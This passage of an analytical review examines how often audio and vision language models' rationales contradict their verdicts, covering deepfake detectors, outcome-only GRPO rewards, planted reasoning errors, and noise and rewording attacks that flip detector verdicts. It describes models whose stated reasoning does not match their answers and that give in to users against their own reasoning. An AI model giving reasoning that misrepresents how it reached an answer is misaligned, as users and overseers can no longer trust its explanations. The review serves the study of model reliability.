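Between 9% and 12% of the rationales in each row differ from the grade in tone, but always by one step. No rationale is positive about a sentence the model graded as bad, or negative about one it graded as good. The table covers 1,941 of the 2,500 test recordings. The rest are missing because the software couldn't extract a usable rationale or tone. If those outputs were unusually muddled, the true rate of disagreement would be higher.

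The rationales match human grades much less closely than they match the model's own grades. When human raters graded a sentence as negative, only 44.5% of the rationales were negative, while 47.4% were neutral and 8.0% were positive. Since the rationales follow the model's grades, most of this leniency must come from those grades. A learner with poor pronunciation could easily get a mark that is too generous and an explanation that agrees with it.

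Agreement weakens as the comments become more specific. Parikh and colleagues extracted the comments in each rationale about particular aspects, words and speech sounds, and correlated them with the model's grades for the same items. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. For whole sentences, the correlations were 0.87 for accuracy, 0.86 for fluency and 0.84 for prosody. They fell to 0.50 for individual words and 0.20 for individual speech sounds.

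One rationale reads "The word TROOPS has a slight error in the second letter". Pronunciation errors affect sounds, not letters, so the model may have relied on the spelling, which was in its prompt. A teacher could probably use such a rationale as a summary of the grades, but not to find out which sound the learner got wrong.

These figures for words and sounds rest on only 256 and 173 cases, and Parikh and colleagues call them approximate because a language model did the extraction. More than 80% of the training labels were "Good" or "Excellent". If the test grades were similarly bunched, even small disagreements would have lowered the correlation a lot. Correlation also doesn't measure how often rationales contradict grades, since rationales that were always exactly one grade too mild would still correlate perfectly with the grades.

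### Emotion recognition: quality scores, but no contradiction rate

For *EmotionThinker*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the explanations of their own model and 16 others from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- factual alignment: whether the explanation describes the speaker, the words and the voice accurately
- interpretative quality: how convincingly it connects these cues to an emotion
- completeness: how many of the relevant cues it covers
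- fluency and structure: how well written it is

EmotionThinker averaged 3.98, and Qwen2.5-Omni, the model it started from, averaged 2.87. Four human reviewers rated 20 outputs from each of five models and also preferred EmotionThinker, by 4.4 to 3.5.

None of the four scores counts contradictions. Interpretative quality comes closest, but an explanation can lose points there just for being vague. GPT-4o's prompt contained the true emotion, facts about the voice, a reference explanation and the model's explanation, but no separate field for the label the model chose, so GPT-4o could detect a contradiction only if the explanation mentioned that label. Otherwise, it might give full marks to a careful case for "sad" about a sad speaker, even if the model then answered "angry".

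EmotionThinker's training uses a trustworthiness weight, which compares the average quality score of explanations given with right answers to the average for those given with wrong answers. The weight doesn't test whether any particular explanation supports its label.

Wang and colleagues also reproduce several models' explanations of one clip, in which a woman says that she has been standing in line for an hour. The correct label is "sad". BLSP-Emo's explanation states that her tone suggests annoyance but concludes that the signs reflect sadness. EmotionThinker's explanation ends with "frustration or irritation", which is not among its nine labels and seems closer to "angry" than to "sad". Elsewhere in the paper, a nearly identical explanation of the same clip ends with "sad or frustrated". A reader inferring the label from these explanations could reasonably pick different labels, but none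 of the quality scores would reflect this.

In *VowelPrompt*, Wang, Hanna and colleagues (2026) did ask people about consistency. Their language model receives a transcript and written descriptions of each vowel's pitch, loudness and length instead of the sound, so the system is not strictly an audio language model. Four people rated 200 rationales from each of two trained versions on three criteria: grounding in the prosody, causal coherence and internal consistency. The published score, which combines all three, is 3.77 out of 5 for VowelPrompt and 3.14 for SpeechCueLLM, an earlier system that describes the prosody of whole sentences. All four raters preferred VowelPrompt, but the combined score can't show whether it contradicted itself less often or only described the prosody better.

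### The telephone that rang three times

The audio question-answering response quoted earlier, which mentions three rings but answers 2, came from Ke-Omni-R, an open model trained with an outcome-only reward. The question was how many times a telephone rings, and *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* gives the correct answer as 3. This is a clear case of dissonance, since the reasoning was right and the verdict was wrong. It is also easier to judge than most deepfake rationales, because a count of three rules out an answer of two.

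The case comes from the test-mini version of MMAU, a benchmark of 1,000 audio questions, of which Ke-Omni-R answers 74.6% correctly. The researchers chose it to illustrate a problem that their training method addresses, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. They compare models by accuracy and by how often a GPT-4o Audio judge prefers one model's reasoning to another's. The judge could prefer a model's reasoning in most comparisons even if that reasoning regularly contradicted the model's answers, as long as the other models' reasoning was worse.

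None of this work reports a contradiction rate for a proprietary audio model. The five models in SARA are all open and fairly small, as is the one that Parikh and colleagues trained. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* includes proprietary models but reports only their accuracy, which is 71.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.5% for GPT-4o Audio. Accuracy sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the contradiction rate, and newer models have since replaced both. Contradiction rates from small, specially trained open models are a poor basis for estimating those of current proprietary models.

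### Why the rates can't be ranked

Audio-Flamingo-3's 93% is a share of passages, while the speech assessor's figure of around 90% is a share of whole rationales, so the difference doesn't show that Audio-Flamingo-3 is more coherent. SARA also has no neutral stance, so a lukewarm passage can count as a full contradiction. The speech study has a neutral category, so a lukewarm rationale is at most one step away from the grade. Without that category, some of the speech study's mismatches would have become agreements and others reversals.

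The mix of labels also matters, because it affects how often stance and verdict would agree by chance. A coherence of 88% gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.33 if 90% of the stances and 90% of the verdicts are "fake", but 0.76 if both are evenly split between "real" and "fake". The two accuracies for Granite suggest that SARA's test sets may have had different mixes, so it isn't clear which kappa is closer to the actual value for SARA's 88%.

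Even the ranking of models within SARA depends on the recordings. For a separate experiment on changes of wording, Nguyen and colleagues used a second set of baseline recordings, apparently the original sentences read by four synthetic voices. Audio-Flamingo-3's average coherence fell from 93% to 70% on these recordings, moving it from first place to fourth. Gemma's fell to 64%, while the other three models stayed within three points of their earlier scores.

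Coherence also depends on the training text. When the researchers retrained four of the models on rationales from Audio-Flamingo-3 instead of Qwen2-Audio, coherence on clean recordings rose to about 93% for Qwen2-Audio and 92% for Phi-4. Gemma's dropped to about 24%, meaning that roughly three quarters of its passages supported the label opposite to its verdict. Its accuracy was only about 51%, so the training had probably failed altogether. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the patterns they found don't depend on which model wrote the training data, but Gemma's result is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

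All these coherence scores also come from recordings similar to the training data or from a handful of synthetic voices. On In the Wild, an external collection of real and fake speech, the five models' accuracy with a rationale was between 37% and 55%. Nguyen and colleagues report no coherence scores for this collection, although an analyst checking a suspicious voice message is more likely to face unfamiliar recordings than clean benchmark files.

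## Why do they disagree, and which of the two is more often right?

At least four things could make a model contradict itself: rewards that score only the answer, a tendency to choose answers by their position in a list, the order in which the model writes its reasons and verdict, and training on rationales whose author already knew the label. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer questions about images and video. The arguments about training should also apply to audio models, which learn from the same kinds of rewards and examples. The rates of contradiction may not, since they vary widely between tasks even within vision.

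### Rewards that ignore the reasoning

Most of the reinforcement learning in these experiments uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each response's reward r with the rewards of a whole group of responses to the same question:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token in a response more probable if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. With an outcome-only reward, the rationale gets whatever credit the verdict earned. Suppose a model generates these four responses to the synthetic bank message:

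| Rationale | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, robotic pitch | fake | 1 | +1 |
| Lively pitch | fake | 1 | +1 |
| Flat, robotic pitch | real | 0 | −1 |
| Lively pitch | real | 0 | −1 |

The verdict "fake" gains both times it appears. "Flat, robotic pitch" gains once and loses once, and so does "lively pitch". Training on this group therefore pushes the model towards answering "fake", but not towards either description or towards giving reasons that match its answer. If the verdict usually followed from the reasons, the first and last rows would be much more common than the other two, and the reward would indirectly favour the true description. An outcome-only reward can therefore improve the reasons only to the extent that the verdict already depends on them.

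*Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model generated several answers from each piece of reasoning, so that the reasoning and the answers could receive separate credit. The two credits had opposite signs in 25.7% of cases for predicting trajectories and 24.8% for detecting objects. These mismatches aren't necessarily contradictions, because reasoning that usually leads to good answers receives positive credit, and an occasional poor answer counts as a mismatch even if it fits the reasoning. But ordinary GRPO samples only one answer per piece of reasoning, so it would penalise good reasoning along with the poor answer.

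Cao and colleagues trained four Qwen vision-language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on spatial questions, maths problems and visual puzzles, using an outcome-only reward. They then had GPT-5 check about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in training for contradictions between the reasoning and the answer. Inconsistency appeared at every stage and often increased with training. In the finished models, it was generally lower on spatial questions than on maths and puzzles. The best of the four on spatial questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, still had a rate of 8.1% there, and 16.3% on one set of puzzles. In one response, the model reasons that a trailer is closer to the camera than a traffic cone, but correctly answers "traffic cone".

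Cao and colleagues blame the reward. However, all three snapshots come from after training had begun, so they don't show how inconsistent the models were to start with. Huang and colleagues did measure this. Their starting point was a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had learned to imitate written reasoning, and they compared it with the same model after GRPO. The figures are the percentage of responses in which the reasoning and the answer agreed:

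| | MathVista (maths), judge model | MathVista, human experts | MMVU (video), judge model | MMVU, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 85.2 | 88.0 | 82.3 | 86.0 |
| After GRPO | 81.3 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 82.0 |

All four comparisons show a drop, but the drops are small. The human experts assessed only 50 responses per benchmark, so their drops amount to three responses on one benchmark and two on the other. Even with 600 responses from each model, the margin of error for the difference between two such rates would be about four points. The training also gave extra reward to correct responses of a certain length, which might have encouraged padding.

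The figures in the top row may be more important. About 15% to 18% of the responses were inconsistent before any reinforcement learning, so most of the inconsistency in the final model could have been there already. Nguyen and colleagues used no reinforcement learning on their audio detectors, yet 7% to 29% of the passages in the detectors' rationales conflicted with the verdict. Outcome-only reward probably leaves existing contradictions in place and may add a few, but it can't be the main cause in Nguyen's detectors.

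### Answers tied to a position in the list

Many benchmarks ask the model to choose from lettered options. Huang and colleagues tested whether models choose by content or by letter. A model watches a video and writes a rationale and an answer. The researchers then shuffle the options and ask for a second answer with the same video and rationale. The score is the percentage of questions on which the two answers match.

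Suppose an audio model writes "the telephone rings three times, so the answer is (C)", and shuffling the answer options moves "3" from C to A. The model will now choose A if it follows the content, but it will stay with C if it follows the letter, even though C is now a different number.

| Training | TempCompass | MMVU | VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.9 | 31.4 | 12.5 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 10.4 | 49.8 | 25.6 |

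Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores to rationales that end with a letter. This is plausible but may not fully explain them. If four options are shuffled at random, a model that always repeats its letter would still match about a quarter of the time, because the chosen option would sometimes stay in place. A score of 5.9% suggests either that the shuffle nearly always moved the chosen option or that something else went wrong as well.

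The test is also an odd measure of coherence, because a model that still picks C is following the last words of its rationale, even though they no longer fit the rest. In normal use nobody shuffles the options, so following the last words causes a contradiction only if the model links the right content to the wrong letter.

GRPO roughly doubled two of the scores and raised the third by more than half, but slightly lowered the judge's rating of how well the reasoning agreed with the answer. So the two tests measure different things, and the reliance on option letters seems to come from imitation rather than from the reward. For audio, this matters most in question answering with lettered options. A detector that answers "real" or "fake" has no letters to rely on, but it might favour whichever label the prompt mentions first. Giving it the same recording and rationale with the labels reversed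 would test this.

### Verdicts written before the reasons

*Reasoning-Enhanced Domain-Adaptive Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes work at TikTok on training models to moderate short videos. When the prompt asked for the answer before the reason, Qwen2.5-VL often gave a wrong answer followed by a correct explanation. Asked whether a video broke the rule against unoriginal content, it answered "Yes", then explained that the images looked like original user-generated content with no watermarks. The explanation was right, and the video did not break the rule.

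A language model can't change a token it has already generated. In this example, the probability of the first token was above 0.67, so the model favoured "Yes" before it had written anything about the video, and its later reasoning couldn't change that answer.

Order may not be the only problem, though. The word "unoriginal" makes the question easy to misread, and "Yes" would have been a good answer to "Is this original?" The model may also have been biased toward answering "yes". Before the additional training, Qwen had an accuracy of 51.7% and an F1 of 67.1% on this rule, on a test set in which half the videos broke it. If the F1 is for the rule-breaking videos, these figures imply that Qwen answered "yes" about 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues don't specify which version of the model gave the quoted response.

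They also don't report how often the problem occurs. Putting the answer first doesn't make it inevitable, since Parikh and colleagues' speech assessor also grades first and none of its measured rationales reversed the grade. Contradictions also occur when the reasons come first, as they do in SARA and both of the vision studies above. The order determines which part can draw on the other. A rationale written after the verdict can build on it or point out that it is wrong, but can't change it, while a verdict written last can contradict all the reasoning before it.

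Hopf, Wu and Timofte (2026), in *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection*, tried both orders when training a detector for fake images, the closest visual equivalent to detecting fake speech. They measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real image. The average AUC was 93.3% before this stage of training, 93.5% after training with the reasons first, and 93.2% after training with the answer first. Individual runs varied by about half a point, so these differences could easily be chance. The detector was tested on one-step answers in all three cases, so the experiment measured how the order affected detection but not coherence.

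### Rationales from an author who knew the label

Someone who knows that a recording is fake can interpret almost any observation as evidence of that, as SARA's two opposite readings of fluent speech show. A model that imitates explanations written this way has to choose an interpretation before it reaches a verdict, without knowing the label. If it guesses wrong and then bases its verdict on the audio, its explanation and verdict will conflict.

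Training by imitation could make this worse. Nguyen and colleagues trained their models to predict every token of the rationale and the verdict. A rationale that covers six aspects of speech may be hundreds of tokens long, while the verdict is only one or a few, so most of the training goes into reproducing the rationale's wording.

This explanation fits the contradictions that appear without reinforcement learning, both in SARA and in Huang and colleagues' starting model, but it is the least tested of the four. In both of SARA's published examples, every passage supports the true label. This could be because the model that wrote the passages knew the answer, or because someone discarded the rationales that didn't fit the label.

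Wang and colleagues had a model write explanations for 300,000 videos and removed those that disagreed with the human labels. This filtering keeps explanations that reach the right label for a bad reason and removes ones that accurately describe misleading visible evidence. The model trained on the remaining explanations therefore gets few examples of such evidence.

A clean test would use two sets of rationales for the same recordings, one written by an author who knew the labels and one by an author who didn't. If the first set produced a less coherent model, label knowledge would be a cause. None of the experiments above makes this comparison.

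### The more accurate side wins more contradictions

When a rationale and a verdict disagree, it is tempting to ask which of them is more trustworthy in general. With a suitable definition, this is the same question as which one wins more often. Let V be the share of recordings with a right verdict, and S the share for which the rationale supports the right label. Cases in which both are right count towards V and S equally, so they cancel out:

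V − S = P(verdict right, rationale wrong) − P(rationale right, verdict wrong)

Whichever is more accurate overall, the verdict or the rationale, must therefore be right more often when the two contradict each other. This holds for any number of labels, as long as a rationale without a conclusion counts as wrong.

Cao and colleagues find that when a response is inconsistent, the final answer is correct more often than the one the reasoning implies. The clearest figures come from the four-way split for visual puzzles shown earlier, where the final answer was right in 78% of inconsistent responses and the reasoning can have been right in at most 22%. A version of the model with extra training for consistency still gave some inconsistent responses on spatial questions, and the final answer was right in 68% of them.

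On the maths benchmark MathVision, by contrast, only 1.48% of all responses combined inconsistent reasoning with a right answer, while 59.24% combined it with a wrong one. The reasoning in those 59.24% may have reached the right answer, but it may also have reached a different wrong answer or none at all.

Huang and colleagues find the opposite pattern in Video-R1-7B, a model for reasoning about video. On MMVU, 18.4% of its outputs had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer. The model's accuracy on MMVU was 62.9%, so it had apparently reasoned correctly in about half the cases it got wrong.

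By the formula, if the answer was right 62.9% of the time, the reasoning must have been right 62.9 + 18.4 − 2.5 = 78.8% of the time. Reading the answer off the reasoning would therefore have raised the model's accuracy by 16 points, to 78.8%, whereas the training method that Huang and colleagues propose reached only 65.6%. Either the model often reasons correctly and then gives the wrong answer, or the standard for "correct reasoning" was generous. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they applied it.

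### The audio evidence mostly favours the verdict

SARA's published figures are enough to settle the question for its five detectors. Since there are only two labels, one side of every contradiction is right. With a for accuracy, C for coherence and D for dissonance, as before, the rationale wins this share of them:

(1 − a) × D / (1 − C)

Granite gets 17.9% of its verdicts wrong, and 17.2% of the passages accompanying those wrong verdicts conflict with them, which amounts to 3.1% of all passages. Since 12% of all passages conflict with their verdict, the passage is right in about 26% of the contradictions and the verdict in about 74%. The table uses unaltered recordings and the accuracy figures that Nguyen and colleagues report alongside the coherence scores.

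| Model | Verdict right, overall | Verdict right when a passage agrees | Verdict right when a passage conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 97% | 98% | 94% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 97% | 98% | 90% |
| Phi-4 | 89% | 89% | 84% |
| Granite | 82% | 83% | 74% |
| Gemma | 77% | 95% | 36% |

For four of the models, the verdict is more likely to be right even when a passage contradicts it. A conflict should make a user a little less confident in the verdict, but not enough to reject it. For Gemma, the user should follow the passage instead, provided that the lower of the model's two published accuracies is the right one to use. Gemma's passages support the right label about 86% of the time, while its verdicts are right 77% of the time.

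Mistakes by the stance classifier probably make the verdicts look more reliable than they are. Most verdicts are right, so most passages wrongly marked as conflicting accompany a right verdict. If the classifier gets a random 5% of stances wrong, correcting for those errors lowers the share of conflicts in which Audio-Flamingo-3's verdict is right from 94% to about 86%. The table also counts each passage separately. Four or five conflicting passages in a six-passage rationale might be much stronger evidence against the verdict than one, but the published averages can't show whether they are.

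On familiar recordings, Granite's and Gemma's one-step answers beat both their rationales and the verdicts that followed. Hopf and colleagues report a similar result for images. Their detector's AUC was 93.5% with a one-step answer but 81.6% when it wrote a rationale first. Part of that drop occurs because the model's scores after a rationale are almost always close to 0% or 100%, so they no longer separate clear cases from doubtful ones. This lowers the AUC even if the verdicts themselves are no worse.

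### Right answers beside planted errors

Researchers can also study contradictions by causing them. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted a false statement about the image, such as the wrong colour for a cap, at the start of the reasoning of ten open vision-language models. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly without the false statement. With it, the models answered only 50% of the questions about photographs of everyday scenes correctly, on average.

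Across all types of question, the reasoning explicitly settled on the false answer in 2,914 responses, and in 742 of these the final answer was still right. In only 22 responses did the reasoning settle on the right answer and the final answer turn out to be the false one. In one of the reproduced responses, the model finishes its reasoning with the false answer, inspects the image again while writing its reply, and gives the right answer.

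The verdict is right in 97% of these contradictions, but the experiment heavily favours it because the researchers inserted the error into the reasoning and chose questions the model could answer. Two of the ten models, MiMo-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, also account for most of the cases. The result shows that a final answer can be right despite bad reasoning, but not how often reasoning goes wrong without an inserted error.

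Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, planted errors in the reasoning of five video models, using 100 questions. The models usually followed the error. In 7% to 49% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of error, they reached a correct answer without mentioning the conflict, and they openly corrected the error in at most 7%. When a model recovers without mentioning the error, its rationale still contains a false statement alongside the right verdict. If audio models behave the same way, a contradiction may mean that the model used the audio again to reach the right verdict but left its earlier reasoning uncorrected.

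### Why Cao and Huang reach opposite answers

The models differ less than the results do, since Cao and colleagues' main model and Video-R1-7B both derive from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But Cao and colleagues went straight to reinforcement learning, while Video-R1 was first trained to imitate a large set of written rationales. Huang and colleagues found the strong attachment to answer letters at that imitation stage. A model that reasons to the right content but then picks the wrong letter would produce the reported pattern of good reasoning and a bad answer.

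The tasks also differ. People can often see at a glance which of two objects is closer, and a vision model may likewise judge this correctly from the image but describe it badly in words. In that case, the verdict should be right more often than the reasoning. MMVU contains expert-level questions about videos, which may require several steps that the model can only carry out in writing. If so, an answer that departs from those steps is more likely to be a mistake. Deepfake detection would then be like judging which object is closer, because the one-step answers are so accurate, while counting telephone rings would be like answering MMVU's questions. That would explain why the verdict is right more often for most of SARA's detectors, although the reasoning was right about the telephone. I find this explanation the most convincing, but it rests on very few tasks.

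The comparison also depends on definitions. Cao and colleagues count reasoning without a conclusion as inconsistent. Reasoning that never names an answer can't be right, so including it makes the verdict look right more often by comparison. Huang and colleagues' categories concern whether the reasoning is correct, so "wrong reasoning, correct answer" could include a flawed argument that still leads to the answer given. A lenient grader might also call reasoning correct because it mentions the right facts, even if it draws the wrong conclusion from them, which would make the rationale look right more often.

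Researchers could settle the question by applying the same procedure to both kinds of model and both kinds of task. A judge that sees neither the verdict nor the true label would record which label each rationale supports, with "none" as a separate option. The researchers could then publish how often each combination of right, wrong and missing verdicts and rationales occurs. For audio, they should include the one-step answer for every recording, since it may be better than both the verdict and the rationale.

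In *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025), models solved competition maths problems, and the researchers then had them complete the solution again from various intermediate points. The most common answer was sometimes right when the original final answer was wrong, and the reverse never happened. This comparison between reasoning and answer is unfair, because it sets a vote among many attempts against a single attempt. But the same method would work well on a six-part audio rationale. One could stop the model after its comments on prosody, then after disfluency, and so on, and ask for several verdicts at each point. If the verdicts were right at first and then went wrong, the written reasons probably caused the error, whereas if they stayed right until the end, the error came in the final step.

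## What happens to the rationale when the audio is altered?

Recordings change as people copy, compress and forward them, and someone can also alter them to fool a detector. Suppose a detector labels the bank message "fake" but labels the same message "real" when it arrives over a noisy phone line. If the rationale still mentions robotic pitch, it contradicts the new verdict and could warn the analyst, but if it changes along with the verdict, nothing in the text reveals the mistake.

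Nguyen and Le (2026) call the helpful kind of contradiction a "silent alarm" in *Analyzing Reasoning Shifts in Audio Deepfake Detection under Adversarial Attacks*, an early version of SARA. They altered the sound of existing recordings, for example by adding noise or shifting the timing, and they altered the wording of synthetic speech, which also changes its rhythm and pitch. The current version of SARA covers five models.

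*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) distinguishes natural variation, such as noise and reverberation, from changes designed to mislead a model. SARA's signal changes mostly resemble natural variation, whereas the researchers chose the wording changes for how well they mislead the model.

### Signal changes make rationales less coherent

The table gives each model's average across the signal changes, in percent. The last two columns show the attack success rate, which conventionally means the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong when the audio is altered.

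| Model | Coherence, before → after | Dissonance, before → after | Verdicts turned wrong, one-step answer | Verdicts turned wrong, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 93.0 → 85.2 | 16.0 → 21.3 | 25.6 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 86.2 → 78.0 | 46.0 → 29.2 | 36.6 | 45.7 |
| Phi-4 | 88.6 → 75.5 | 16.7 → 36.1 | 40.7 | 46.1 |
| Granite | 88.0 → 73.4 | 17.2 → 27.8 | 34.4 | 49.7 |
| Gemma | 70.6 → 43.2 | 83.4 → 67.9 | 30.6 | 49.1 |

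Coherence fell in all five models, by 14.2 points on average. The stance classifier processes only text, so noise in a recording can't affect it directly, though muddled rationales may be harder to classify.

Writing a rationale also made every model easier to mislead. On average, changes to the audio signal reversed about a third of the one-step answers, but almost half of the verdicts that followed a rationale.

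One of the published training examples suggests a possible cause. In its passage on sound quality, audible noise is given as evidence of a voice synthesiser, while in the example for a genuine recording, a clean sound is described as normal. If a model learned this rule, adding noise to a genuine recording would make its quality passage support "fake". The passage would then contradict a verdict of "real", or the verdict would change to match the passage and be wrong. However, two examples can't show how often the training data taught this rule, and over both kinds of alteration, coherence fell more for prosody (from 84.6% to 71.7%) than for quality (from 81.7% to 75.3%).

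### Do the contradictions expose wrong verdicts?

If dissonance warned of altered audio, it should rise after an alteration. After signal changes, it rose by 5.3 points in Audio-Flamingo-3, 10.6 in Granite and 19.4 in Phi-4, but fell by 16.8 in Qwen2-Audio and 15.5 in Gemma, for a mean rise of about 0.6 points. No single aspect of speech gives a reliable warning either, since dissonance moved by less than two points for each of the six aspects when averaged over the models and both kinds of alteration.

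Nguyen and Le emphasise that dissonance reached 78.2% in one case, which was Gemma under one type of signal change. Gemma's dissonance on the unaltered recordings was 85.8%, so the alteration lowered it.

The direction of the change may not even be stable within a model. When the researchers retrained Qwen2-Audio on rationales from Audio-Flamingo-3, signal changes raised its dissonance by 5.8 points instead of lowering it. Something similar may apply to text models. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when a user keeps challenging a model's answer, some models give in although their reasoning still supports the original answer. This happens often in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, which reason in a separate channel, but much less in Gemma 4, which reasons within its reply.

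A change in dissonance is also hard to interpret because the wrong verdicts before and after the alteration come from mostly different recordings. Qwen2-Audio got only about 3% of the unaltered recordings wrong, so its initial dissonance of 46% is based on a few unusually difficult cases. After the signal changes, nearly half of its verdicts were wrong, mostly on recordings it had previously judged correctly. The share of all passages that were dissonant rose from about 1% to 13%, even though the rate per wrong verdict fell.

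A more useful test is whether passages contradict wrong verdicts more often than right ones. One can estimate this from the published averages if one treats the attack success rate as the share of verdicts that are wrong after the audio is altered. The relation between coherence, accuracy and dissonance then gives the rate at which passages contradict right verdicts. The last two columns show how often the verdict is right when the passage contradicts it.

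| Model | Passages that conflict with wrong verdicts | Passages that conflict with right verdicts | Verdict right in a conflict, unaltered | Verdict right in a conflict, after signal changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 21% | 9% | 94% | 33% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 29% | 16% | 90% | 39% |
| Phi-4 | 36% | 15% | 84% | 32% |
| Granite | 28% | 25% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemma | 68% | 46% | 36% | 41% |

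A contradiction is therefore some evidence that the verdict is wrong. Contradictions are more common with wrong verdicts than with correct ones in every model, clearly so in Phi-4 but barely in Granite. If the recordings that a model had misjudged from the start stayed wrong, the last column would range from 23% to 39%, and contradictions would look slightly more useful.

When the audio is altered, a rationale that contradicts the verdict is more likely to be right than the verdict, even in the four models where the verdict is more likely to be right when the two conflict on clean recordings. This is only weak evidence that the rationales are reliable, because the verdicts are about as accurate as random guesses. Between 51% and 63% of the rationales support the correct label, while 50% to 54% of the verdicts are correct.

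Checking for contradictions between the passage and the verdict also misses most errors. In every model except Gemma, at least 64% of the passages that accompany a wrong verdict support it. When a passage agrees with the verdict, the verdict is right only 51% to 64% of the time.

Nguyen and Le also argue that signal changes expose contradictions while wording changes suppress them, because dissonance was significantly higher after signal changes. In the five-model results, it averages 36.5% after signal changes and 18.0% after wording changes, but most of this difference existed before the alterations. The two tests used different unaltered recordings, on which dissonance was already 35.9% and 19.9%.

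They also report a correlation of −0.79 between coherence and dissonance, which they describe as a trade-off. Much of this correlation follows from how overall coherence is calculated, because dissonance has more weight when more verdicts are wrong. If all verdicts are wrong, coherence is exactly 100% minus dissonance.

### Wording changes and the coherently wrong model

Wording changes lowered coherence by only 3.9 points on average, but the models reacted very differently. These figures average over four synthetic voices.

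| Model | Coherence, before → after | Dissonance, before → after | Verdicts turned wrong, one-step answer | Verdicts turned wrong, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 69.7 → 73.4 | 27.4 → 25.8 | 95.6 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 87.9 → 80.6 | 2.8 → 9.6 | 82.8 | 31.5 |
| Phi-4 | 89.5 → 69.0 | 34.4 → 33.4 | 31.1 | 52.6 |
| Granite | 85.4 → 67.0 | 22.1 → 9.9 | 94.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemma | 64.0 → 86.9 | 12.6 → 11.2 | 54.9 | 82.8 |

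Phi-4 lost 20.5 points of coherence, while Gemma gained 22.9. The mean change in dissonance is −1.9 points, although SARA's text gives −4.03. Granite's results for an American male voice are also hard to believe, because an attack success rate of 97% and dissonance of 10.3% imply a coherence of at least 87%, but the published figure is 68.5%. These numbers are compatible only if the new wording also corrected many verdicts that had been wrong.

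Gemma's most extreme result was for an American female voice. The wording changes overturned every correct verdict, yet coherence was 95.3% and dissonance only 4.7%. Nguyen and Le conclude that the new wording led the model to invent a persuasive case for the wrong label.

The figures for the unaltered recordings suggest instead that coherence rose because more of Gemma's verdicts became wrong and so matched rationales that were already wrong. All the recordings in this test are synthetic, so "fake" is always the right verdict. Before the wording changed, 54.4% of Gemma's verdicts were right, coherence was 50.0%, and dissonance was 4.3%. These figures imply that only about 12% of the rationales given with right verdicts supported them, so Gemma often answered "fake" after arguing for "real". Across all verdicts, about 92% of rationales supported "real" before the change and about 95% did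 afterwards.

With the other three voices, the rationales did change. The share of passages that supported "real" rose from between 34% and 57% before the wording changes to between about 64% and 82% after them. The new wording seems to have pushed both the rationale and the verdict toward the wrong answer.

Whatever the cause, a wrong verdict is harder to catch when the rationale agrees with it than when the rationale contradicts it, because a coherence check won't flag it. A reader may also mistake six agreeing passages for six independent pieces of evidence, although one model generated them all from the same recording. If the analyst's bank message came with such a rationale, reading it more carefully would only make the "real" verdict look better supported.

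Exposing the error requires evidence from outside the rationale, which the one-step answer sometimes provides. For a British male voice, wording changes overturned 67% of the verdicts Gemma gave after writing a rationale, but only 2% of its one-step answers. But for the American female voice, Gemma's one-step answers were right only 3.1% of the time even on the unaltered recordings, so comparing them with the verdicts given after a rationale would have shown agreement on the wrong label.

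This also happens with images. *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (2024) finds that written reasoning makes vision-language models only slightly harder to fool with altered images. In one example, the rationale explains that the black-and-white pattern on a panda's body resembles a bison. False evidence in text can have a similar effect on audio models. When Wan and colleagues gave a detector acoustic measurements from the wrong recording, its verdicts got worse and its rationales were less well grounded.

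Models may be particularly vulnerable to wording because they give too much weight to what a speaker says. *DEAF* (2026) tests audio models on recordings whose words conflict with the emotion in the voice or the background sounds. The models scored below 25% on robustness to either kind of conflict, although people could still hear the acoustic cues. If the words affect the rationale and the verdict in the same way, both can go wrong without contradicting each other. In SARA, though, new wording also changed how the synthetic voice sounded, so the models may have reacted to the sound.

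### Contradictions beside right verdicts

The same calculation as before shows that, after wording changes, passages contradict right verdicts more often than wrong ones in every model except Phi-4. For Granite and a British female voice, about 48% of passages contradict the verdict when it is right, compared with 11% when it is wrong. An analyst who treated a contradiction as a sign of error would mostly have questioned correct "fake" verdicts.

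Because the test includes no genuine speech, this may partly reflect a general tendency of the passages to support "real". The same gap complicates the finding behind the subtitle of SARA's early version, "The Reasoning Tax versus Shield Bifurcation". Nguyen and Le argue that reasoning protects models that perceive audio well (the shield) and harms the others (the tax). Qwen2-Audio appears strongly shielded, since the share of its verdicts that are overturned falls from 83% to 32% when it writes a rationale. Granite's share falls from 94% to 52%, while those of Phi-4 and Gemma rise by 21 and 28 points.

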